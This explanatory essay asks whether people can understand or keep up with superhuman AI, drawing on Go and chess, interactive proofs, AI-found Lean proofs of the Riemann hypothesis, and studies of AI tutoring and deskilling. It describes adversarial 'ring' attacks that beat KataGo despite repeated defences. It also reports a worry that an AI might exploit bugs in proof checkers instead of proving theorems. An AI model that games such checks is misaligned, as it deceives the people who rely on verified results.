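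KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker using a slightly different ring won 56 percent of its games against a version from May 2024, even when that version searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91 percent of its games against an earlier version that searched fewer positions per move.

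For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version could handle all the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, beat it 81 percent of the time when the defender used a moderate amount of search. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, which was also vulnerable to rings. To a human player, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against.

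A machine can therefore be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. People can still contribute, at least for now, because someone who understands the rings can tell that KataGo is about to lose when KataGo's own evaluation doesn't show it. But people needed a program to find the weakness, and another program could presumably look for the next one. The trick also hasn't made people competitive with KataGo in ordinary play.

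### Human-computer chess teams

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov tried playing with a computer's help. In 1998 he and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation, so the weaker player gained more from them.

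In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters with strong machines took part, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with ordinary computers. They were very good at deciding which program to consult and which positions to examine more closely. Kasparov concluded that weak players using computers with a good method could beat a strong computer alone, and could also beat strong players using computers with a worse method.

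Teams still seemed to have an advantage nine years later. In a 2014 tournament open to both, teams won 53 games and programs on their own won 42, according to Kevin Kelly. We can't tell from those totals how large the advantage was, since the two sides may not have played the same number of games.

A person improves on a program's play only by overruling it, and only if the good decisions gain more than the bad ones lose. Suppose that the person is right in a share *p* of disagreements, gaining *g* on average when right and losing *l* when wrong. Overruling helps if

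*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

If *g* and *l* are equal, the person has to be right more than half the time. That was possible in 2005, when programs often misjudged long-term plans and a patient amateur could catch these errors by comparing several programs. As programs improved, they made fewer mistakes, and a person who disagreed with one was more likely to be wrong. Someone who never overrules the program avoids this risk but doesn't improve on the program's play.

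In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the international federation lets them use programs. Nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have been draws. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw in chess, as it does in noughts and crosses, so a person working with a near-perfect program may be unable to improve on its moves.

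## Whether people could understand what a far greater mind discovers

A correspondence chess player can play a program's move without knowing why it is best. His results won't suffer, but he won't learn anything. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas learned from them, though researchers had selected only ideas that another network could learn quickly. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether there are ideas that no person could learn from any teacher.

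### Universal explainers and closed minds

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there is no limit to what people could understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that a human mind can understand anything that has an explanation, given enough time and memory. He bases this claim, called explanatory universality, on an analogy with computers. Turing showed in 1936 that one simple machine, with the right program, could do the work of any other computing machine. A home computer from 1985 could therefore run this year's best AI model, given enough disks and time. Deutsch thinks human minds have crossed a similar threshold. If so, a superintelligence would differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both. He likens the belief that other minds could grasp truths ours never could to belief in the supernatural.

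The opposite view, that some theories are beyond human understanding, is usually called cognitive closure, a name the philosopher Colin McGinn gave it in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A kind of mind is closed to a theory if it can never form the concepts the theory needs. McGinn believed that humans are closed to the explanation of how brains give rise to consciousness. He thought the explanation involved nothing magical and that another kind of mind might find it quite simple.

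The linguist Noam Chomsky divided questions into problems, which people can hope to solve, and mysteries, which they can't. He reasoned that a brain equipped for some kinds of thought must be unfit for others, just as an embryo whose genes equip it to grow arms can't also grow wings. One of his examples was a rat that can be trained to follow complicated routes through a maze. It will never learn to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it can't form the concept of a prime number.

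Hinton used the same example at the Starmus festival, in a discussion that El Cronista's *Geoffrey Hinton, padre de la IA y premio Nobel* dates to 19 October 2026. According to elDiarioAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that machines would come to understand things people never will, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. He added that if a far superior AI tells you something is true, you had better believe it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who was on the same panel, insisted that the usefulness of such systems would depend on whether their answers were correct and could be checked.

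The least that people could get from a superintelligence is belief in a true result. They might also be able to check the result, but not to understand it or build on it. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil the quadratic formula. She can check it on a particular equation by putting the answers back in. She understands it once she can derive it, which takes a trick called completing the square. If she understands it well enough, she might go on to look for a formula for equations with *x*³ in them, as Italian mathematicians did in the sixteenth century.

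### What follows from the universality of computation

Any program that a machine runs, a person could carry out by hand with a pencil and enough paper. A language model with 100 billion connection strengths does about two operations with each of them to produce one token. At one operation per second, day and night, that would take

2 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 6,300 years

for roughly three-quarters of a word. Still, the person would get the same token as the machine. Turing's result therefore does show that no machine could write down a sentence that a patient enough human couldn't also have produced.

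A person could write down a sentence stating a discovery without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without knowing what they mean. Searle meant this as an argument against machine understanding, and a standard reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Even if that reply is right, the man still can't read the answers.

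Turing's kind of universality is also easy to achieve. Matthew Cook proved that a row of black and white cells can run any program using one fixed rule, which sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours, yet nobody thinks the cells can explain anything. Deutsch accepts that a universal explainer must be more than a universal computer, and he argues mainly from history that people qualify. Brains that evolved for life on the savannah have worked out why stars shine, and he sees no reason for that success to stop at any particular point. But the history of science contains only the explanations people managed to find, so we can't use it to judge how many they would have missed.

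The condition about time and memory also matters a great deal. *The Mathematician at the Wall*, an essay on the Riemann hypothesis, explains that a computer can always check a finished proof, but that in any rich enough part of mathematics no method can tell in every case whether a proof exists. It follows that some short statements have enormously long proofs. If a formula could give an upper limit on the length of each provable statement's shortest proof, a computer could try every possible proof up to that length and so determine whether one exists. Since no method can do this in every case, no such formula exists.

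Even a superintelligence couldn't write down the longest of these proofs. It would outdo people on the proofs that are short enough for a machine to write down but too long for a person to get through in a lifetime. Deutsch could call those proofs understandable in principle, but that wouldn't help anyone understand one in practice.

### Rats, language and writing

Nobody can explain prime numbers to a rat. A six-year-old with a pile of counters can learn that twelve can be split into equal rows, but seven can't unless each row has just one counter. She can then find out for herself that eleven is like seven.

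Language and writing also take people beyond what their brains can picture. On a flat map, the distance between two points is √(*x*² + *y*²), where *x* and *y* are how far apart they are in each direction. In a room it is √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²). No one can imagine a fourth direction at right angles to the other three, but anyone can write √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*² + *w*²) and start proving things about four-dimensional space. This shouldn't be possible if human concepts were as fixed as a rat's. It is the best reason to think the comparison with animals fails, because people have a general method, which rats lack, for getting past the ideas that come naturally to them.

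Hinton could answer that a rat couldn't have described the advantage of language either, so our failure to imagine a further advantage proves little. Writing may also have limits. It helps people work around their small working memory by letting them deal with an idea in pieces, which works as long as the pieces make sense separately. If an idea had twenty parts that made sense only when grasped all together, people couldn't understand it even with every part written down. Nobody has produced an example, but a human philosopher would struggle to produce one even if such ideas existed.

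Any proof in ordinary mathematics can be broken into steps small enough for a person to check, though there may be too many to check in one lifetime. But a person can follow every step without seeing why the proof works. Students discover this when they copy a correct proof from the board and can't reconstruct it that evening.

### Certainty without an explanation

People can sometimes check an answer without seeing any of the reasoning behind it. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found an example involving graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the dots of one can turn it into the other.

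Graphs A and B each have six dots, numbered 1 to 6. In graph A, the lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1 form a hexagon. In graph B, the lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–1, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–4 form two separate triangles. Both graphs have six lines, and every dot has two of them, but no renumbering will turn A into B because the hexagon is all in one piece. Graphs with thousands of dots may not differ so obviously, and nobody has found a method that can quickly check, for all graphs, whether renumbering will turn one into another.

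Suppose that a superintelligence, the prover, claims that two huge graphs are not isomorphic. A person, the verifier, tests the claim like this:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles the numbers on its dots at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover has to name the graph she started from.

In the small example she might show the lines 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–2. These make two triangles, so the prover answers B. If the graphs really are different, a powerful enough prover will be right every time. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, and even an unlimited intelligence can only guess. It would pass 20 rounds with a probability of

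(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million.

The verifier is now practically certain that the graphs differ, but she has learned nothing else, including how they differ. She tossed the coin, so she knew the right answer to each question before the prover gave it and could have written out the whole conversation on her own.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved a much more general result, IP = PSPACE, which means that two sets of yes-or-no problems are the same. IP is the set of problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a verifier who has limited time but can toss coins. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer could solve with limited memory, however long it took. In both definitions, the limit grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

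His method turns the prover's claim into a statement about polynomials, which are expressions such as *x*³ + 2*x*. To defend a false claim, the prover must give a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the verifier picks a point at random from *p* values, the false polynomial matches the true one there with a probability of at most *d*/*p*. With *d* = 100 and *p* = 1,000,000,000, that is one in ten million. The prover must then defend the polynomial's value at that point, and the questioning continues until the verifier can do the last calculation herself.

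One problem in PSPACE is determining who would win from a given position in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On a large board, this probably takes longer than the age of the universe to work out. A superintelligence that knew the answer could convince an amateur with a laptop that White was winning, but this wouldn't make her better at Hex.

This undermines Hinton's advice more than his comparison. Even if people are like rats beside the machine, they don't always have to take its word. They would be wise to check its claims, since KataGo was already far better than any person at Go when it judged doomed rings of stones to be safe. But Shamir's theorem applies to precise mathematical questions. Nobody has a similar protocol for testing a machine's claim that a new constitution would make people happier, and its claim that a drug is safe would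 still need a trial.

### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematicians began to receive results like this in large numbers in 2026. In July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so a system can score highly without helping anyone understand why its answers are right.

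*Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and wrote it out in full in a programming language called Lean. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts from a model it hadn't released. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported. In *After the heroes* (2026), McBurnett describes downloading all the Lean proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them".

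The largest result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from the expected count. Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, which would take one person 145 working years to read at a minute per line.

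Lean checks a proof with a small program called a kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and another took just over three. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's developers and users declared full confidence in the proof a day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, several checkers had accepted the proof, and two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement.

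Only people could decide whether the formal statement was the right one, because Lean would just as readily accept a correct proof of a different theorem under the same name. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that volunteers read the relevant definitions by hand, and that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. There were few enough definitions to read this way, but nobody could have read the roughly 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the proof.

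Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that letting one computer program check another's work is less circular than it seems, because the two have little in common. An AI model works by statistics, while a kernel follows exact rules. Programmers have also written kernels in several languages, so a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another. But the programmer Joachim Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers this year, and some people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the proof. Breitner hasn't seen an AI try this without being told to, but he built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept false proofs. The Riemann proof passed that checker too.

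### Explaining the Riemann proof

Alpöge admitted in his note that he hadn't mastered large parts of the argument. In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof one doesn't fully understand. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share, follow and gain insight from.

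A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have some value even if no person could understand it. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. If a paper shows that a claim about primes holds provided the hypothesis is true, the proof would establish that claim, and the paper's author wouldn't need to know why the hypothesis is true. People can therefore build on a result they don't understand, at least in this limited way.

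A human proof released on the same day shows that an argument people can read isn't always more reliable. Alessandro Masullo had worked on the 940-page proof for almost 12 years without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

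Before Alpöge's announcement, Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, had given interviewers two reasons why people might fail to understand an AI's proof. The AI might have explained it badly, or the proof might be too complicated to read in a lifetime. He thought a proof of the second kind would make mathematicians surer of something they already believed and change little else. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises the interviews.

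So far, the Riemann proof seems hard to understand mostly because it has been badly explained. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version in ordinary prose ran to about 60,000 pages, that Alpöge's earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke, and that Alpöge expected most of the material to prove unnecessary. Within ten days, McBurnett writes, some of his colleagues had worked with Claude to cut the Lean version to about 300,000 lines. Reading those at a minute each would take two and a half working years, roughly what a doctoral student might spend on a hard subject. A mathematician in Arizona wrote a 73-page account that lists the steps readers must still take on trust.

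One of OpenAI's October results was a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said a few weeks later that he could summarise the argument in half a page. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, said the proof of the weaker version used many ideas people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, he found the proof of the full hypothesis completely different.

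Deutsch would expect this pattern, in which unreadable results become readable once enough people work on them. But AI did much of the work on the shorter versions, so people are partly relying on the machine's account of its own discovery. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) warns that an AI can make a proof easy to read but hard to learn from. People writing up a proof usually leave traces of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apology, and readers know to slow down there. An AI can smooth these traces away, and readers may then feel that they understand more than they do, like the people who thought they had learned as much from an AI's false claims as from its true ones.

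The mathematics of 2026 is also a weak test of cognitive closure. Tao points out that AI systems learned from theories that human mathematicians had spent centuries organizing. Every term in a Lean file also traces back through a chain of definitions to a few rules that a person can learn. If McGinn is right, there are concepts that people couldn't form even with such help, and a proof that is only 58 times too long is no evidence about those concepts.

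### Too many proofs

A verified proof still has to become part of what mathematicians know. Tao describes five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. AI has greatly sped up the first two. He expects proofs to pile up at the later stages because those depend on people's time. He considers the last stage the most valuable.

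*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that Tao's list of five stages starts too late. Before Turing could prove his 1936 results, he had to notice that mathematics could describe a clerk mechanically following a rulebook. None of the stages covers that kind of noticing. People may still contribute most there, though nothing about it suggests that a superintelligence couldn't do it.

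Machines have already begun building on machine results. Within ten days of the Riemann announcement, according to McBurnett, the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of related number systems, assuming three published theorems are correct. Most mathematicians were still trying to understand how the original proof worked.

### Chiang's interpreters

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined where this might lead in *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a very short story written as a journal editorial and published in *Nature* in 2000. In the story, no human scientist has submitted original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people whose parents had them genetically altered before birth, now make the discoveries and share them directly from brain to brain. Journals for ordinary humans print second-hand translations. Some human scientists interpret them, while others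 take metahuman devices apart to find out how they work.

The editorial defends interpreting the metahumans' discoveries because interpreters might notice a use that the metahumans, who don't share ordinary people's concerns, had overlooked. An example is a treatment that would let adults gradually raise their own intelligence to the metahuman level. If that happened, understanding someone else's discovery would help humans more than making a smaller one of their own.

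Chiang's scientists depend on poor translations because the metahumans make little effort to teach them. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, said in the same interviews as Litt that he hopes AI will become better than people at interpreting and explaining proofs as well as finding them. Human interpreters would then have little to do except learn. If the AI wanted to teach them, they would presumably understand far more than Chiang's scientists do, but they might still not keep up with its discoveries.

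If people needed ten years, even with excellent teaching, to understand what the machines discover in one, they would fall nine years further behind every decade, even if Deutsch is right that they could eventually understand any result.

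## Whether using AI strengthens or weakens human thinking

Nobody knows how good a superintelligent teacher would be, but researchers have begun to measure how ordinary AI affects people who learn and work with it. Some learn more than they would from a good human teacher, while others, sometimes using the same model, end up knowing less than people who had no help.

Suppose a pupil has to solve 3*x* + 7 = 22. One program prompts her to work out what she could subtract from both sides and, after she replies, what to do about the 3. Another gives her the answer, *x* = 5. Her worksheet ends up the same, but the first program provides instruction, because she still does the work. With the second, she delegates the work and misses the practice people need to form and keep a skill. If she delegates often enough, the result is deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because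 a machine does the work instead.

Some deskilling isn't worth worrying about. For example, few people can still work out a square root by hand, and most people don't mind.

### Bloom's two standard deviations

Much of the hope for AI tutors goes back to 1984, when the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that pupils with a personal tutor did two standard deviations better than pupils in an ordinary class. On a bell curve, that puts the average tutored pupil ahead of about 98 percent of the class. No school could afford a tutor for everyone, so Bloom asked researchers to find a cheaper method that worked as well. His figure is still cited in work on AI, including *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, a study of pharmacy students. The students who used its tutor scored higher than those who didn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

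Bloom took his number from experiments by two of his doctoral students. Children studied a new subject, such as probability, for about three weeks and then took a test on just that subject. The tutored children also had to reach a higher mark on regular quizzes before moving on, so the tutor wasn't the only difference between the groups.

Later estimates are much smaller. Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan (2020) pooled 96 randomised trials of tutoring and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile. Matthew Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken (2024) reviewed 265 trials and found that the effects were only a third to a half as large in the studies that most resembled large American school programmes. The benchmark for AI tutors should therefore be well below two standard deviations.

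### AI tutors against human teachers

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with good classroom teaching, in which students worked on problems in groups while experienced instructors gave feedback. According to the preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, 194 students on a Harvard physics course took part. Each student had one lesson on surface tension and one on fluid flow. Half learned the first topic from the AI and the second in class, and the other half did the reverse.

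The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI lesson. The gain from the AI was therefore more than twice as large:

(4.5 − 2.75) / (3.5 − 2.75) ≈ 2.3

The AI lesson was also slightly shorter, with a median of 49 minutes compared with 60. Miller and Kestin have since described the gains as nearly one standard deviation.

KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that the tutor was instructed to encourage students to think and try a problem before it revealed the answer. It used the same activities as the class and the feedback notes that Kestin had prepared for his own teaching. Much of the expertise therefore came from him, while the AI let each student go at their own pace and ask as many questions as they liked. The students took the test straight after each lesson, so the result doesn't show how much they remembered by the end of term.

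Harvard students are unusually good at learning, so trials in ordinary schools are more informative. Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) at the World Bank tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria, in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot while teachers supervised. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils outside the programme. But the other pupils had no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the additional hours.

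Google and the education company Eedi avoided that problem in a 2025 trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who got a maths question wrong could get help by text chat, either from a human tutor or from Google's LearnLM model. A human tutor checked each of the model's messages before sending it, and about three-quarters needed little or no editing. Pupils who had worked with the model then solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for those who had worked with a human tutor. The trial was small and Google was testing its own model, but pupils couldn't solve the new problems just by repeating answers from the chat.

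The largest gain comes from a trial of social skills described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of the evidence. In the trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed them and gave advice. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. The participants did all the communicating themselves.

The gains from AI appear more modest in surgical training. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a meta-analysis covering 268 people, found that students taught by AI scored 0.20 points higher when experts rated their technique, but it rated the evidence as low-certainty. The AI also put more unnecessary load on their attention. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, another meta-analysis, includes one trial that found no significant difference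 between AI and human tutors and another in which the AI did better.

### Pupils who asked for the answer

GPT-4 also harmed learning when pupils could use it freely. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some classes got a plain chat program similar to ChatGPT, others got a version designed as a tutor, and the rest had only their textbooks and notes. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam on similar problems without help.

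*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, contains the scores. Here they are out of 100, with adjustments for the pupils' earlier grades:

| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chat program | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor version | 65 | 32 |

Pupils who used the plain program scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group in practice but 17 percent lower in the exam. The tutor version removed nearly all of this harm. Its users scored more than twice as well as the textbook group in practice but no better when they worked on their own. Better practice scores therefore don't necessarily mean that pupils have learned more.

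The two programs differed in more than whether they gave answers. The tutor version had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, while the plain program had to solve the problems itself. The pupils' most common message to the plain program was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent that message ten times for each problem, the reply was right only 51 percent of the time. The pupils may simply have learned wrong methods.

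To test this, Bastani and colleagues checked whether pupils did especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems the program tended to get wrong. They found no clear link for errors in reasoning, which caused most of the program's wrong answers. Its arithmetic errors may have hurt pupils' results slightly. They concluded that the main problem was pupils using the program as a crutch.

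Pupils with the plain program didn't notice that they had learned less, and pupils with the tutor version overestimated how well they had done in the exam. People who can't tell that a tool is harming their learning have little reason to stop using it.

Teachers may make a similar mistake. The education think tank FutureEd describes a later experiment by Alp Sungu, one of Bastani's co-authors, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Sungu thinks teachers may be letting AI produce homework and lesson plans with little input of their own, and that the material is worse as a result. His draft has not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

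### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who want to learn something for their work might use AI more carefully than teenagers do. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by asking 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several jobs at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, could ask for help from an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

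The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives the averages as 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The paper also puts the difference at 17 percent, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

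The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had asked for:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
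| For a few questions, then to write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| To find and check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| To explain concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| To write code and explain it | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| To write the code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as those without AI. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with.

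Shen and Tamkin told all participants to finish as fast as they could, which encourages people to delegate to AI, but most employers do the same. Keeping people from using AI was hard even in an experiment. In an early pilot, 35 percent of those assigned to work without it used it anyway.

The trial lasted about an hour, so it can't show what years of such work would do. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose style of practice suggested AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those who had qualified for two major contests, the ICPC and the IOI. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, those who shifted more towards that style even performed better without AI. This is probably because qualification selects people who use AI alongside their own practice and excludes people who use it instead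 of practising. These findings are correlational, but they fit the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's table.

Students may also have started practising less. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time studying problems AI could easily do, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

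### Colonoscopists without their AI

Pupils and new users of Trio had no skill to lose yet. The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. Zhou (2025) reviews the study from a practising doctor's point of view in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a program that points out possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The doctors used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

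Differences between the patients before and after could explain some of the fall. But one known difference, that the later group included more men, should have led the doctors to find more adenomas, because men are more likely to have them. Adjusting for this and other factors makes the estimated effect slightly larger, with the odds of finding an adenoma falling by 31 percent instead of about 27. Zhou still considers the differences between patients a major concern, because the adjustment probably missed some of them. She adds that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, and cancers in 8 examinations compared with 6 earlier, so they may mainly have missed the less dangerous growths.

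Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so the doctors may instead have picked up a new habit. Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the program was on, presumably because they were waiting for it to point something out. A habit like that might disappear quickly once a doctor noticed it, but Budzyń and colleagues didn't test for recovery. There is also evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a reassuring sign.

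While the program is running, patients seem to benefit. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors with AI found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations, against 36.7 percent without. Suppose that AI adds 8 percentage points when it is on, and that having used it costs 6 points when it is off. If the doctors use it for a share *s* of their patients, the clinic finds more adenomas overall when

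8*s* > 6(1 − *s*), or *s* > 43 percent.

This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different hospitals and Zhou's hospital found no benefit from a similar program. But it shows why a clinic might reasonably accept some deskilling. Patients would be better off as long as the machine kept working, even though the doctors would be worse at the job alone.

### The essay study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) has attracted the most attention of any study in this area, though it didn't test a job skill. The researchers recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people while they wrote short essays. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and a third had no tools. Each person wrote three essays this way. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity at one electrode was less closely linked to activity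 at another. They also had trouble quoting from their own essays and felt less ownership of them.

Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain connectivity was still lower in some frequency bands than that of people who had worked unaided from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call this effect "cognitive debt".

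Kosmyna herself rejects the common claim that the study proves AI damages the brain. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, she explains that stronger connectivity isn't necessarily good, because it can mean that someone is thinking hard, but also that they are thinking inefficiently or feel overwhelmed. People who switched from writing on their own to using ChatGPT showed more connectivity in the last session, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the program simply stops people from thinking.

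In a comment on the study by Kosmyna and colleagues, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object that the study ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 false positives by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues corrected for this in places, but Stanković and colleagues couldn't work out exactly how. The original paper also reports one result from the fourth session in opposite directions on different pages.

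The quoting result is easier to believe but less surprising, since people tend not to remember sentences they didn't write. The search engine group quoted their essays as well as the group without tools, so outside help wasn't itself the problem. In *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, a randomised experiment, Georgiou (2025) found that students who wrote with ChatGPT reported less mental engagement than students who wrote alone. Neither study shows that anyone became less able to think.

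### Teams of people and AI

Deskilling might matter less if people and AI did better together than either could alone, because people would still be needed. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments to test whether they do. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

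How well people and AI did together depended largely on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. People who were good at identifying birds could tell when to trust the AI, while those who were bad at judging reviews often overruled it when it was right. Teams also did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

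Experiments since then suggest that the difficulty remains with better models. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Some left out important symptoms when they described the problem to the model, and some ignored a correct suggestion.

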